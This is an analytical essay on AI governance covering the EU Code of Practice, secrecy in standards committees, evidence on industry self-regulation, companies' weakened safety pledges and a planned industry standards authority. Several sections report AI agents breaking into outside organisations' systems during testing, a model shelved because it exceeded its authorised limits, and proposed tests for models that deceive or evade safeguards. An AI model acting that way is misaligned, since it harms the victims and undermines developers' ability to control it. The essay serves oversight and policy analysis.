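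The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills the gap. Independent experts drafted it in about ten months, with comments from around a thousand participants. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A developer that signs the safety chapter accepts ten commitments. It must write a safety framework and look for systemic risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It must analyse each risk, partly by testing the model, and may go ahead with the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining its decision, and notify the office of serious incidents.

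In the earlier example of a model that can hack, the Code would require the developer to compare the model with risk levels defined in advance, add safeguards if its risk was unacceptable by those levels, and withhold the model if the safeguards were inadequate. The developer would still define the levels itself, but it would have to defend them to a public authority, which no ISO auditor can make it do.

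The eighth commitment concerns who inside the company answers for the risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the developer must allocate four responsibilities, give the people who hold them enough money, staff, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. For the hacking model, the company might divide the responsibilities like this:

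| Responsibility | Who might hold it | What that person or group would do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board | Question the decision to release the model |
| Ownership | The head of the team that built it | Make sure the team tests the model and adds safeguards |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer | Check the team's methods and follow the risk after release |
| Assurance | Internal auditors | Tell the board whether the other three are doing their work |

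This commitment addresses a gap that Ziosi and colleagues found in developers' own frameworks, but it was not very clear. The European Commission thought the four responsibilities needed explaining, so it published its report in October 2026, more than a year after the Code. The report compares the responsibilities with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns them into a checklist, which a company could complete even if nobody listened to its risk officer.

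By August 2025, the Code's signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the initial list.

Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply, and must show it by some other adequate means. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, far more than California's $1 million per violation.

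The European Commission describes the Code and harmonised standards as similar practical tools, but only a standard gives a presumption of conformity. If the Commission suspects that a signatory's tests are too weak, it does not have to start by presuming they are adequate. This suits a field where good practice is still changing, because a presumption based on the tests of 2025 could have protected developers whose models had since become too advanced for those tests.

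The Code also avoided the delays at JTC 21. If the Commission requested a standard for frontier models in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286, the text would appear in early 2030. But the faster process gave national standards bodies no vote on the Code and left developers free to reject it. For frontier models, the EU has in effect adopted the division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi recommend, though the slower part, a formal standard, does not exist yet.

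### Who sits on JTC 21

JTC 21 has participants from more than 20 countries, including large and small companies, researchers, consumer groups and other non-profit organisations. The number from each group is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that "a few large companies" dominated AI standard-setting and that the biggest technology companies had too many seats.

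The European Commission replied that it held no official statistics, but cited a survey that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the complaint, because the Commission's summary does not say how many people answered, and "independents" might include consultants who work for technology companies. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them, so nobody can check the answers against a list of members.

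Even an accurate headcount would not measure influence, because experts can contribute very different amounts of time. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees gave figures of 80 hours a week for industry specialists and five for civil society. Those figures are unlikely to be typical, but if they were, 40 industry experts would contribute 3,200 hours a week and 60 civil society experts 300, so industry would do over 90% of the work with 40% of the seats.

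Four organisations that the EU recognises as representatives of wider interests take part in JTC 21. The EU helps to pay for their work on standards in every field, of which AI is only one:

| Organisation | Interests it represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group responsible for EN 18286 |
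| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

Other groups, such as the children's rights charity 5Rights, are also active, so the committee is not made up only of large companies. A representative of small businesses, rather than of a frontier developer, leads the group that wrote the committee's first standard. But the Commission concedes that the four organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

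The Commission also defends a strong role for industry, because companies will be the main users of the standards and the work needs people who know how AI products are built. These are good reasons to have industry experts on the committee, but not to keep their employers secret.

### Secrecy and the Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory asked for public affiliations for the experts, disclosure of consultants' clients, public minutes and working documents, and a better balance of interests. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025).

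The dispute depends partly on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In the James Elliott case of 2016, the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. But people normally have to buy standards, and the national standards bodies depend on the income. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of several harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and it refused. On 5 March 2024, the court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing them, because citizens must be able to read the law.

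The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that are part of EU law, but holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. On that reasoning, anyone has been able to demand EN 18286 from the Commission since October 2026, while the drafts of the other AI standards remain closed. The Commission argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that it did not hold the minutes or a list of affiliations.

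CEN and CENELEC answered the Ombudsman through an annex to the Commission's reply. Under their rules, working documents should stay within the participating bodies. They pointed out that anyone can comment on a draft during the enquiry, and said they had done more to inform the public about AI than about other subjects, citing a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is useful for following the progress of each project, but it tells readers that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body for details.

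The reasonable arguments for some secrecy don't apply to a list of experts and their employers. Experts may find it easier to compromise if their early positions stay private, and a free draft that closely resembles the final standard could reduce sales. But publishing the names of the people who wrote EN 18286 would not deter anyone from buying it.

The Commission also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, which require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said this would exclude the companies that build AI. That is a fair objection to a ban on conflicts of interest, but Corporate Europe Observatory's request that consultants name their clients could be met without excluding anyone.

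In a letter of 30 April 2026, Anjinho welcomed the Commission's detailed answers but wrote that important questions about transparency remained. According to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the court had not decided whether the public interest might also require access to minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting to discuss what legal means the Commission had to make the standards bodies more open.

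When people can read a standard matters more under the accelerated procedure. The 2024 ruling lets them read it once it has legal effect, when they can no longer change that edition. Before then, the enquiry may be their only formal opportunity to comment, and JTC 21 can defer their comments to the next version. Someone who wanted to know why the committee chose a weak requirement for hiring software would need the minutes.

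On 27 November 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission to improve transparency around the standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). An ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply. But the Commission already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they involve small companies and civil society. If it ever requests a standard for frontier models, it could require from the start that the standards bodies publish their experts' employers and clients, although they would be free to turn the request down.

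## Do voluntary standards restrain companies that have reasons to ignore them?

Voluntary standards can restrain a company when outsiders check its work and can penalize it for falling short. Otherwise, a company can join a scheme and carry on as before, as many American chemical companies seem to have done in the 1990s. Frontier developers have kept some of their voluntary promises on AI but weakened or dropped others that were burdensome to keep. They have also paused training and held back a model when no law required it.

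### When compliance pays

A company that cares only about money will follow a standard if the benefit of complying, plus the expected penalty for not complying, exceeds the cost of complying. In symbols, it complies when B + pF > C, where B is the benefit, p the chance of a penalty, F the size of the penalty and C the cost.

Suppose a developer has revenue of $5 billion a month and gains nothing from complying with a standard. The standard calls for another month of safety tests before the developer releases a new model, and the delay would cost it 5% of one month's revenue. Compliance would then cost $250 million, plus the price of the tests.

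California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Even a certain penalty of that size would not change the developer's decision, because it would have to expect 250 of them before complying made financial sense. The EU's AI Act allows a fine of 3% of turnover, which would be $1.8 billion for this developer. Complying would then make financial sense once the chance of the full fine passed about 14%.

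These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If a rival released its model first and took 5% of the developer's revenue for a year, the delay would cost $3 billion, and even a guaranteed fine of $1.8 billion would be too small to make compliance worthwhile. If compliance instead brought in $100 million from cautious customers, about an 8% chance of that fine would be enough.

Both penalties punish breaches of the law, so a developer that ignores a purely voluntary standard risks neither. pF is therefore zero, and the benefit of following the standard has to outweigh the cost by itself. That benefit can be substantial, since it includes fewer accidents, easier recruitment and less risk of strict regulation, but some of it goes to the developer's rivals. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) points out that a whole industry often suffers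 when its members fail to regulate themselves. If one AI developer causes a disaster, the public may stop trusting all of them. Each developer therefore gains from the others' caution and is tempted to let them pay for it.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989, the industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

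The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together contained over 100 management practices. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it prescribed procedures and let each company choose its own targets. For example, the code on pollution called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size. Companies assessed themselves every year and sent the results to the association, but did not need outside verification. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but in the programme's first decade it never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

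King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 American facilities from 1987 to 1996, including many that belonged to companies outside the programme, using the reports of toxic chemical releases that factories have to file with the Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

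Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. King and Lenox are cautious about the slower improvement because it was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for lasting differences between companies. They are more confident that the programme did not speed up its members' progress.

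The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Without a comparison between members and non-members, the association could have presented this as a success. There is no similar public record of the harm caused by each frontier AI developer, so a voluntary AI standard could fail in the same way without anyone being able to prove it.

King and Lenox offer two explanations for the failure. Companies with poor records have a reason to join a scheme that cannot exclude them, because membership makes them look like their more careful competitors. After joining, they can complete the required paperwork and skip the expensive work, because nobody checks whether they have done it.

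The study measured routine pollution and could not show whether Responsible Care prevented accidents, which are too rare to compare in this way. This seriously limits how well the result applies to AI, because the worst risks from frontier models are closer to an accident like Bhopal than to a factory's everyday emissions.

### Certified management systems

ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, has a better record. It sets no limit on pollution and is open to companies that have broken the law. But, as with ISO/IEC 42001, a company has to pass outside audits to get and keep a certificate.

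In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied 3,709 American facilities subject to air pollution law, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They estimated that certification reduced the time a facility spent in breach of the law by about 25 days a year. The estimated effect was smaller among facilities with perfect records, which suggests that the standard did more for companies with something to correct. Their paper *Covenants with weak swords* found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than uncertified ones.

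The estimate of 25 days relies on a statistical adjustment for the kinds of facility that choose to seek a certificate. The averages in the paper differ by only about four days a year, with certified facilities in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. Potoski and Prakash also could not tell which other voluntary programmes the facilities had joined. Research on environmental management systems in general is divided, and *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements* (2020) cites several studies with less optimistic findings.

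Potoski and Prakash suggest that certification reduces lawbreaking in two ways, although they did not test either directly. A management system helps companies notice violations they commit because they don't know what the law requires or have lost track of their own operations. An outside audit makes deliberate violations harder to hide.

The facilities in both cases already had a law to obey. Government inspectors visited them and could penalise them, and facilities that were inspected more often were more likely to get certified. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would work as well if the law were weaker. Most frontier developers face weaker law, because no law yet limits how dangerous a model's capabilities may be.

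The evidence on ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, suggests that companies improve most where they themselves benefit. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies in California that adopted the standard with similar companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in total. The adopters were far more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales, employment and pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell only slightly, and the total cost of injuries did not fall. Better quality attracts customers, whereas much of the benefit of preventing an injury goes to the worker. Companies that were already well run may have been more likely to adopt the standard, so it may not have caused all of their growth.

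### Why some programmes work better

The American nuclear industry created a stricter system than any of these. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations assesses the companies that run nuclear plants. By the time of King and Lenox's study, the institute had twice given an assessment to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

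| Programme | Who checks | What a company risks if it falls short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The company itself | Expulsion, in theory | Toxic emissions fell no faster than at other companies |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | Its certificate, and legal penalties if it pollutes illegally | Fewer breaches of the law and larger cuts in pollution |
| ISO 9001 | Outside auditors | Its certificate, and customers who require one | Faster growth but little change in injuries |
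| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | The institute | Disclosure to a regulator that can close the plant | Lower risk of accidents, in Rees's judgement |

The two programmes with the best safety results combined outside checks on companies with a government that could act on bad behaviour. King later reached a similar conclusion about industry self-regulation in general in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He wrote that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and tend to have impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. Responsible Care moved in this direction. By 2002 it had replaced its codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

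ISO and IEEE can provide a forum, and independent certifiers can check compliance, but neither can threaten companies that don't comply. Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has only a small number of companies, which are easier to watch than 1,500 chemical firms. But a frontier developer that stops for a month might lose customers to a rival, whereas nuclear plants could close for repairs without losing theirs because regulation limited competition.

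### What AI companies did with their promises

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting their weights from theft. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

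The companies' scores largely match their incentives. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. But 11 scored zero on protecting model weights, which is expensive and which customers cannot see. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%, perhaps because the largest developers face the most scrutiny and can afford more staff to document their work.

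A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, since it may have had good security and kept the details secret. A company with a high score might have done the same things without making a promise. Wang and colleagues attribute some of this uncertainty to the commitments themselves, because much of the wording was vague and the White House set up no way to monitor what companies did.

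The commitments companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 were more demanding. The 20 companies that eventually signed promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

Only 12 companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. Eight of those frameworks included conditions for halting development. All the signatories had promised to stop developing a model in an extreme case, but no more than two-fifths had explained when they would do so. The eight companies without a framework included all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*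 (2025).

Existing frameworks leave developers a lot of freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 developers against 65 criteria and found a median of 18%. The highest score was Anthropic's, at 34%. A company that copied its competitors' strongest commitment on each criterion would score 54%. The gap between such a company and the median was widest on governance, where it would score 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on internal audit. Developers can reasonably say that nobody yet knows how to calculate the risk of a catastrophe, but that doesn't explain the lack of internal auditors, who are routine in banking.

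Some commitments have become weaker. In February 2025, xAI promised to have outside experts test its safeguards. The August version of its policy said only that xAI might show such experts unredacted copies of its publications. Several developers also measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released, so if one company lowers its standards, others could use that to justify lowering theirs.

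### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company abandoning a burdensome promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that in 2023 the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic removed the pledge in a new version of the policy on 24 February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

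In the calculation above, C had grown as Anthropic's rivals sped up, while pF had stayed close to zero. Anthropic's reasoning is somewhat persuasive. If the most cautious developer stops while the others continue, a less cautious company will still build the dangerous model and control it. However, every developer, including the one in the lead, can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The argument better supports a rule that binds all developers at once.

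Anthropic at least announced the change and gave its reasons, whereas xAI weakened its promise without a clear explanation. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for regular risk reports and external review, which could help outsiders see what the company is doing. But Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, so anyone holding the company to its commitments has to check which version applies.

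ISO/IEC 42001 would not have preserved the pledge, because a certified company can change its own criteria for acceptable risk. A stricter standard could require a developer to give several months' notice before weakening a safety commitment. Customers, employees and legislators would then have time to object, although the developer could still go ahead.

### Would an audit have prevented the 2026 incidents?

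In 2026, agents from several developers accessed external computer systems without permission, mostly during training or testing. These incidents provide a rough way to judge what voluntary standards could achieve. The table lists five ways such an incident can happen or get worse, and what standards could do about each. These assessments are judgements, because no one has tested them experimentally.

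| Failure | Would an audited standard have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Engineers leave a test environment connected to real systems | Plausibly, if they had to check the isolation before each risky test and keep the results |
| The developer does not notice what its agents are doing | Plausibly, if someone had to monitor the agents and have the power to stop them |
| The developer tells the victim late or through the wrong channel | Very likely, because an auditor can check for deadlines and a working list of contacts |
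| Agents find an unknown way out of a carefully sealed environment | Probably not, because the auditor would know no more than the engineers |
| Managers understand the danger and run the test anyway | No, if the standard lets them decide how much risk to accept |

Public accounts contain examples of the first three. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had attributed its models' breaches of three organisations to misconfigured tests. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack shows that the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI did not contact the Australian government until months after the break-in at the government's health statistics portal.

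No developer profits from a badly sealed test environment. Such failures look more like ignorance and poor organisation than deliberate rule-breaking, and Potoski and Prakash think a management system can correct the first two. Voluntary standards therefore have a better chance of preventing these failures than of influencing a decision to release a profitable model, where the developer may gain from taking the risk.

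To restrain a company, a standard has to be specific enough. Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate did not prevent its models' break-ins, and an annual audit comes too late for a test environment used for only a few weeks. A certifier could do more by turning the October 2026 incident practices from NIST and two security agencies into a checklist for each test.

### Pauses that no law required

Developers slowed down in 2026 without a legal order, which is the strongest evidence that their motives are not purely financial. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, six months after it dropped its pledge to pause. In September, Reuters cited a report that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a model that did not reliably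 stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions delayed the companies in a very competitive market. The managers who made them may simply have thought it wrong to continue, but they also had unusually strong practical reasons for caution, because a second public accident could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws. Both motives probably played a part, and nobody outside the companies can separate them.

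The shelved model would also have been a poor product, because businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. A model that obeys every user, including one who wants to attack a hospital, is a harder test of voluntary restraint, because most customers would be satisfied with it and the hospital might not be a customer at all.

The developers also decided for themselves what to pause, how long to wait and what evidence would justify starting again. A standard could settle these points before the next incident. It might require a developer to stop the affected training as soon as an agent reaches an outside system, and to resume only after an independent reviewer confirms that the cause is fixed. Pausing would be less of a competitive disadvantage if every developer followed the same rule, since a company that stopped would know that its rivals would have to stop in the same situation.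 But each developer would need some assurance that the others would comply, which is partly why developers have turned to outside auditors in a voluntary White House accord and are planning a standards authority of their own.

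## Would a standards authority run by frontier developers work better?

A standards authority run by frontier developers could update its tests much faster than ISO and would find it easier to examine unreleased models. But it would probably not restrain its founders unless a government could punish them for ignoring it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning such a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They originally wanted the US government to oversee it, but that plan stalled in August 2026. By early December, the companies had not publicly confirmed a launch or explained what powers SAFA would have.

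### Hassabis's proposal

The idea gained momentum on 14 July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a US standards body for frontier AI. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms under a federal agency. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, described roughly this procedure:

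1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that reaches the thresholds counts as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are public.
2. The developer voluntarily submits the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for signs that it deceives people or evades its safeguards. Federal agencies help with tests that bear on national security.
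4. The developer and the body work together on any critical weakness that appears after release.
5. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

The body would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write its own and keep them secret, since a developer that knows the questions can train a model to do well on them without making it any safer. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted most of the board to be independent and hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

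The wording on timing is weak because "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could submit a model the day before release and still comply. A review before release would also come too late for a model that attacks someone during testing, as OpenAI's agents did.

Hassabis did not say who would decide when the tests were reliable enough to become mandatory. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said the plan needed a clear route from voluntary to mandatory rules (Kahn, *A FINRA for AI?*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted to skip the voluntary stage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his alternative as a federal agency, like the one for aviation, that could block releases from its first day.

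### How the federal plan stalled

Developers had a practical reason to want a permanent standards body, which would at least tell them in advance what they had to do. In June, a US export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had vetted.

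The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI quickly supported the proposal, as did David Sacks, a White House adviser who had generally opposed technology regulation. On 20 July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with input from industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, would have overseen it.

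Officials drafted an executive order, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hess (2026) wrote in *US still pinning down AI approach* that progress had reportedly stopped by 28 August. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* attributes the delay to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, who took their concerns about an industry-funded regulator to the president. Musk had called Hassabis's proposal a good starting point only weeks earlier, so early praise for the idea did not reliably predict who would accept an actual regulator.

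The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of later reporting by The Information. The companies were therefore left with the industry's part of Hassabis's plan but no federal supervisor.

### What SAFA would do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies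 would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

Most of the public details come from that last report and its unnamed sources, so they may change. 李 lists four functions:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
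- qualify independent auditors.

The last two would fill gaps. Wang and colleagues found that vague wording made companies' promises to the White House hard to check, and from 2028 Illinois will need people who can audit frontier developers. SAFA's working group had not decided whether the body should also test models itself.

The group was considering candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the US government's testing centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet contacted some of the candidates. Christiano's two positions show how hard it may be to find experts on frontier models who have no connection to a developer.

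Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, would probably be outside the first round of assessments. They could come under SAFA's standards later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would set the capability thresholds, but the working group had not decided who could join and help choose them.

### How SAFA compares with FINRA

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerages, licenses their staff and monitors trading for manipulation, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). FINRA is private, but its power over brokerages comes from federal law.

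| Feature | FINRA | SAFA, on the information public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokerages that deal with the public | Undecided, and no law requires anyone to join |
| Rules | The SEC must approve most of them | No government approval planned |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not disclosed |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then to the courts | Not disclosed |
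| Funding | Fees from members | Not disclosed, but probably from the founders |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Undecided, though Hassabis wanted an independent majority |

The companies have not confirmed any of FINRA's main features for SAFA. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that they have not set out its enforcement powers. By law, a brokerage that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public. SAFA has no such law behind it, so if it told a member not to release a model that could attack hospitals, the member could resign and release it the next day.

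A contract could partly replace the missing law. Each member might deposit money that it would lose if it released a model against SAFA's decision. The developer in the earlier example would lose $250 million by waiting a month, so its deposit would have to be at least that large to make waiting worthwhile on financial grounds alone. Members could also promise in their safety frameworks to follow SAFA's decisions. California could then enforce the promise under SB 53, but only with a penalty of up to $1 million.

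Even with legal powers, FINRA has not been reliably strict. Kahn reports that a former FINRA head of enforcement thought its fines were too low, because some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label risky firms as "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in investment disputes, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

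### Other bodies with similar tasks

SAFA's founders already have a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up and which also works on safety and industry standards. SAFA is meant to have more power to act than the Forum, and perhaps to take part in tests directly. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations in response to public worry.

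The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary but has a wider membership than SAFA. Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed it alongside SAFA's three founders. The companies promised internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside audits and board supervision, and agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026).

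CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines that officials and the companies added on 3 December. Each company should form its team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and a board committee should meet to review its compliance. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and before SAFA can certify that they are competent. The companies will also choose their own auditors, so SAFA could be useful if it set a common qualification for auditors and was willing to refuse it.

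The US government's testing centre, part of NIST, already does some of the work that SAFA might take on. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the administration decided to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" in official documents. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) gives its new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Some members of SAFA's working group think the centre lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add to those it already runs. They had not agreed on who would do what.

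CAISSI has also had leadership trouble. Its director resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had earlier replaced its first choice because he once worked for Anthropic. But a government centre has an advantage in handling secrets. A body that tested every frontier model before release would be an obvious target for spies, and its findings might help an attacker. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recommend deciding in advance which results are public, which only the developer sees and which are classified. CAISSI could keep the weapons-related tests, while SAFA concentrated on audits and incident reports.

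### What developers could do better

Frontier developers employ many of the people who know how to test the newest models, and they own the computers needed to do it. They could also act quickly, for example by updating a test every quarter, while an ISO standard can stay unchanged for five years. Even in one quarter, the tasks a model can complete alone would grow about 70% longer at the doubling time of four months assumed earlier.

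Access may be their biggest advantage. Nguyen and colleagues point out that outside testers currently need each company's permission, which it grants under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. The founders could promise SAFA several years of access to all their models, including those they use only internally, so that it could examine risks during training.

A shared rule could also mean each member loses less by pausing, provided developers outside SAFA are not close behind. Meta's absence is therefore a problem for the founders as well as for Meta.

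### Founders who write their own rules

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have a strong interest in tests that their own models could pass. If they paid equal shares of SAFA's budget, any one of them could cut it by a third by leaving. Nguyen and colleagues compare this arrangement to credit ratings, where companies selling bonds paid the agencies that rated those bonds. Public trust in those ratings fell sharply in the 2008 financial crisis.

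Nguyen and colleagues would fund each job from a different source. AI companies could pay for shared testing tools, but not for deciding what counts as safe. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. This separation would remove the most direct conflict of interest, although Nguyen and colleagues do not say who would fund the rule-writing. They also want each company to commit money and access together in a multiyear agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

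Competitors worry about being shut out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needed guardrails but objected to who would write them. The cost of complying could also be harder for small developers to bear. If tests and audits cost $20 million a year, a developer with annual revenue of $60 billion would spend 0.03% of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%.

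Hassabis would avoid much of this burden by exempting models below the frontier. But basing the exemption on general ability can leave dangerous models unreviewed. If SAFA raised its thresholds whenever the best models improved, a model that could attack hospitals might need a review in January but not in December, even though its hacking ability hadn't changed. Better defences might have reduced the danger by then, but SAFA would have to check. It should base the exemption on the harm a model could do to people, regardless of how it ranks against other models.

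Open models make the choice harder. Nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release may be the only chance to prevent harm. That is a good reason to test the most dangerous open models, and also a reason to give their developers a vote on the tests.

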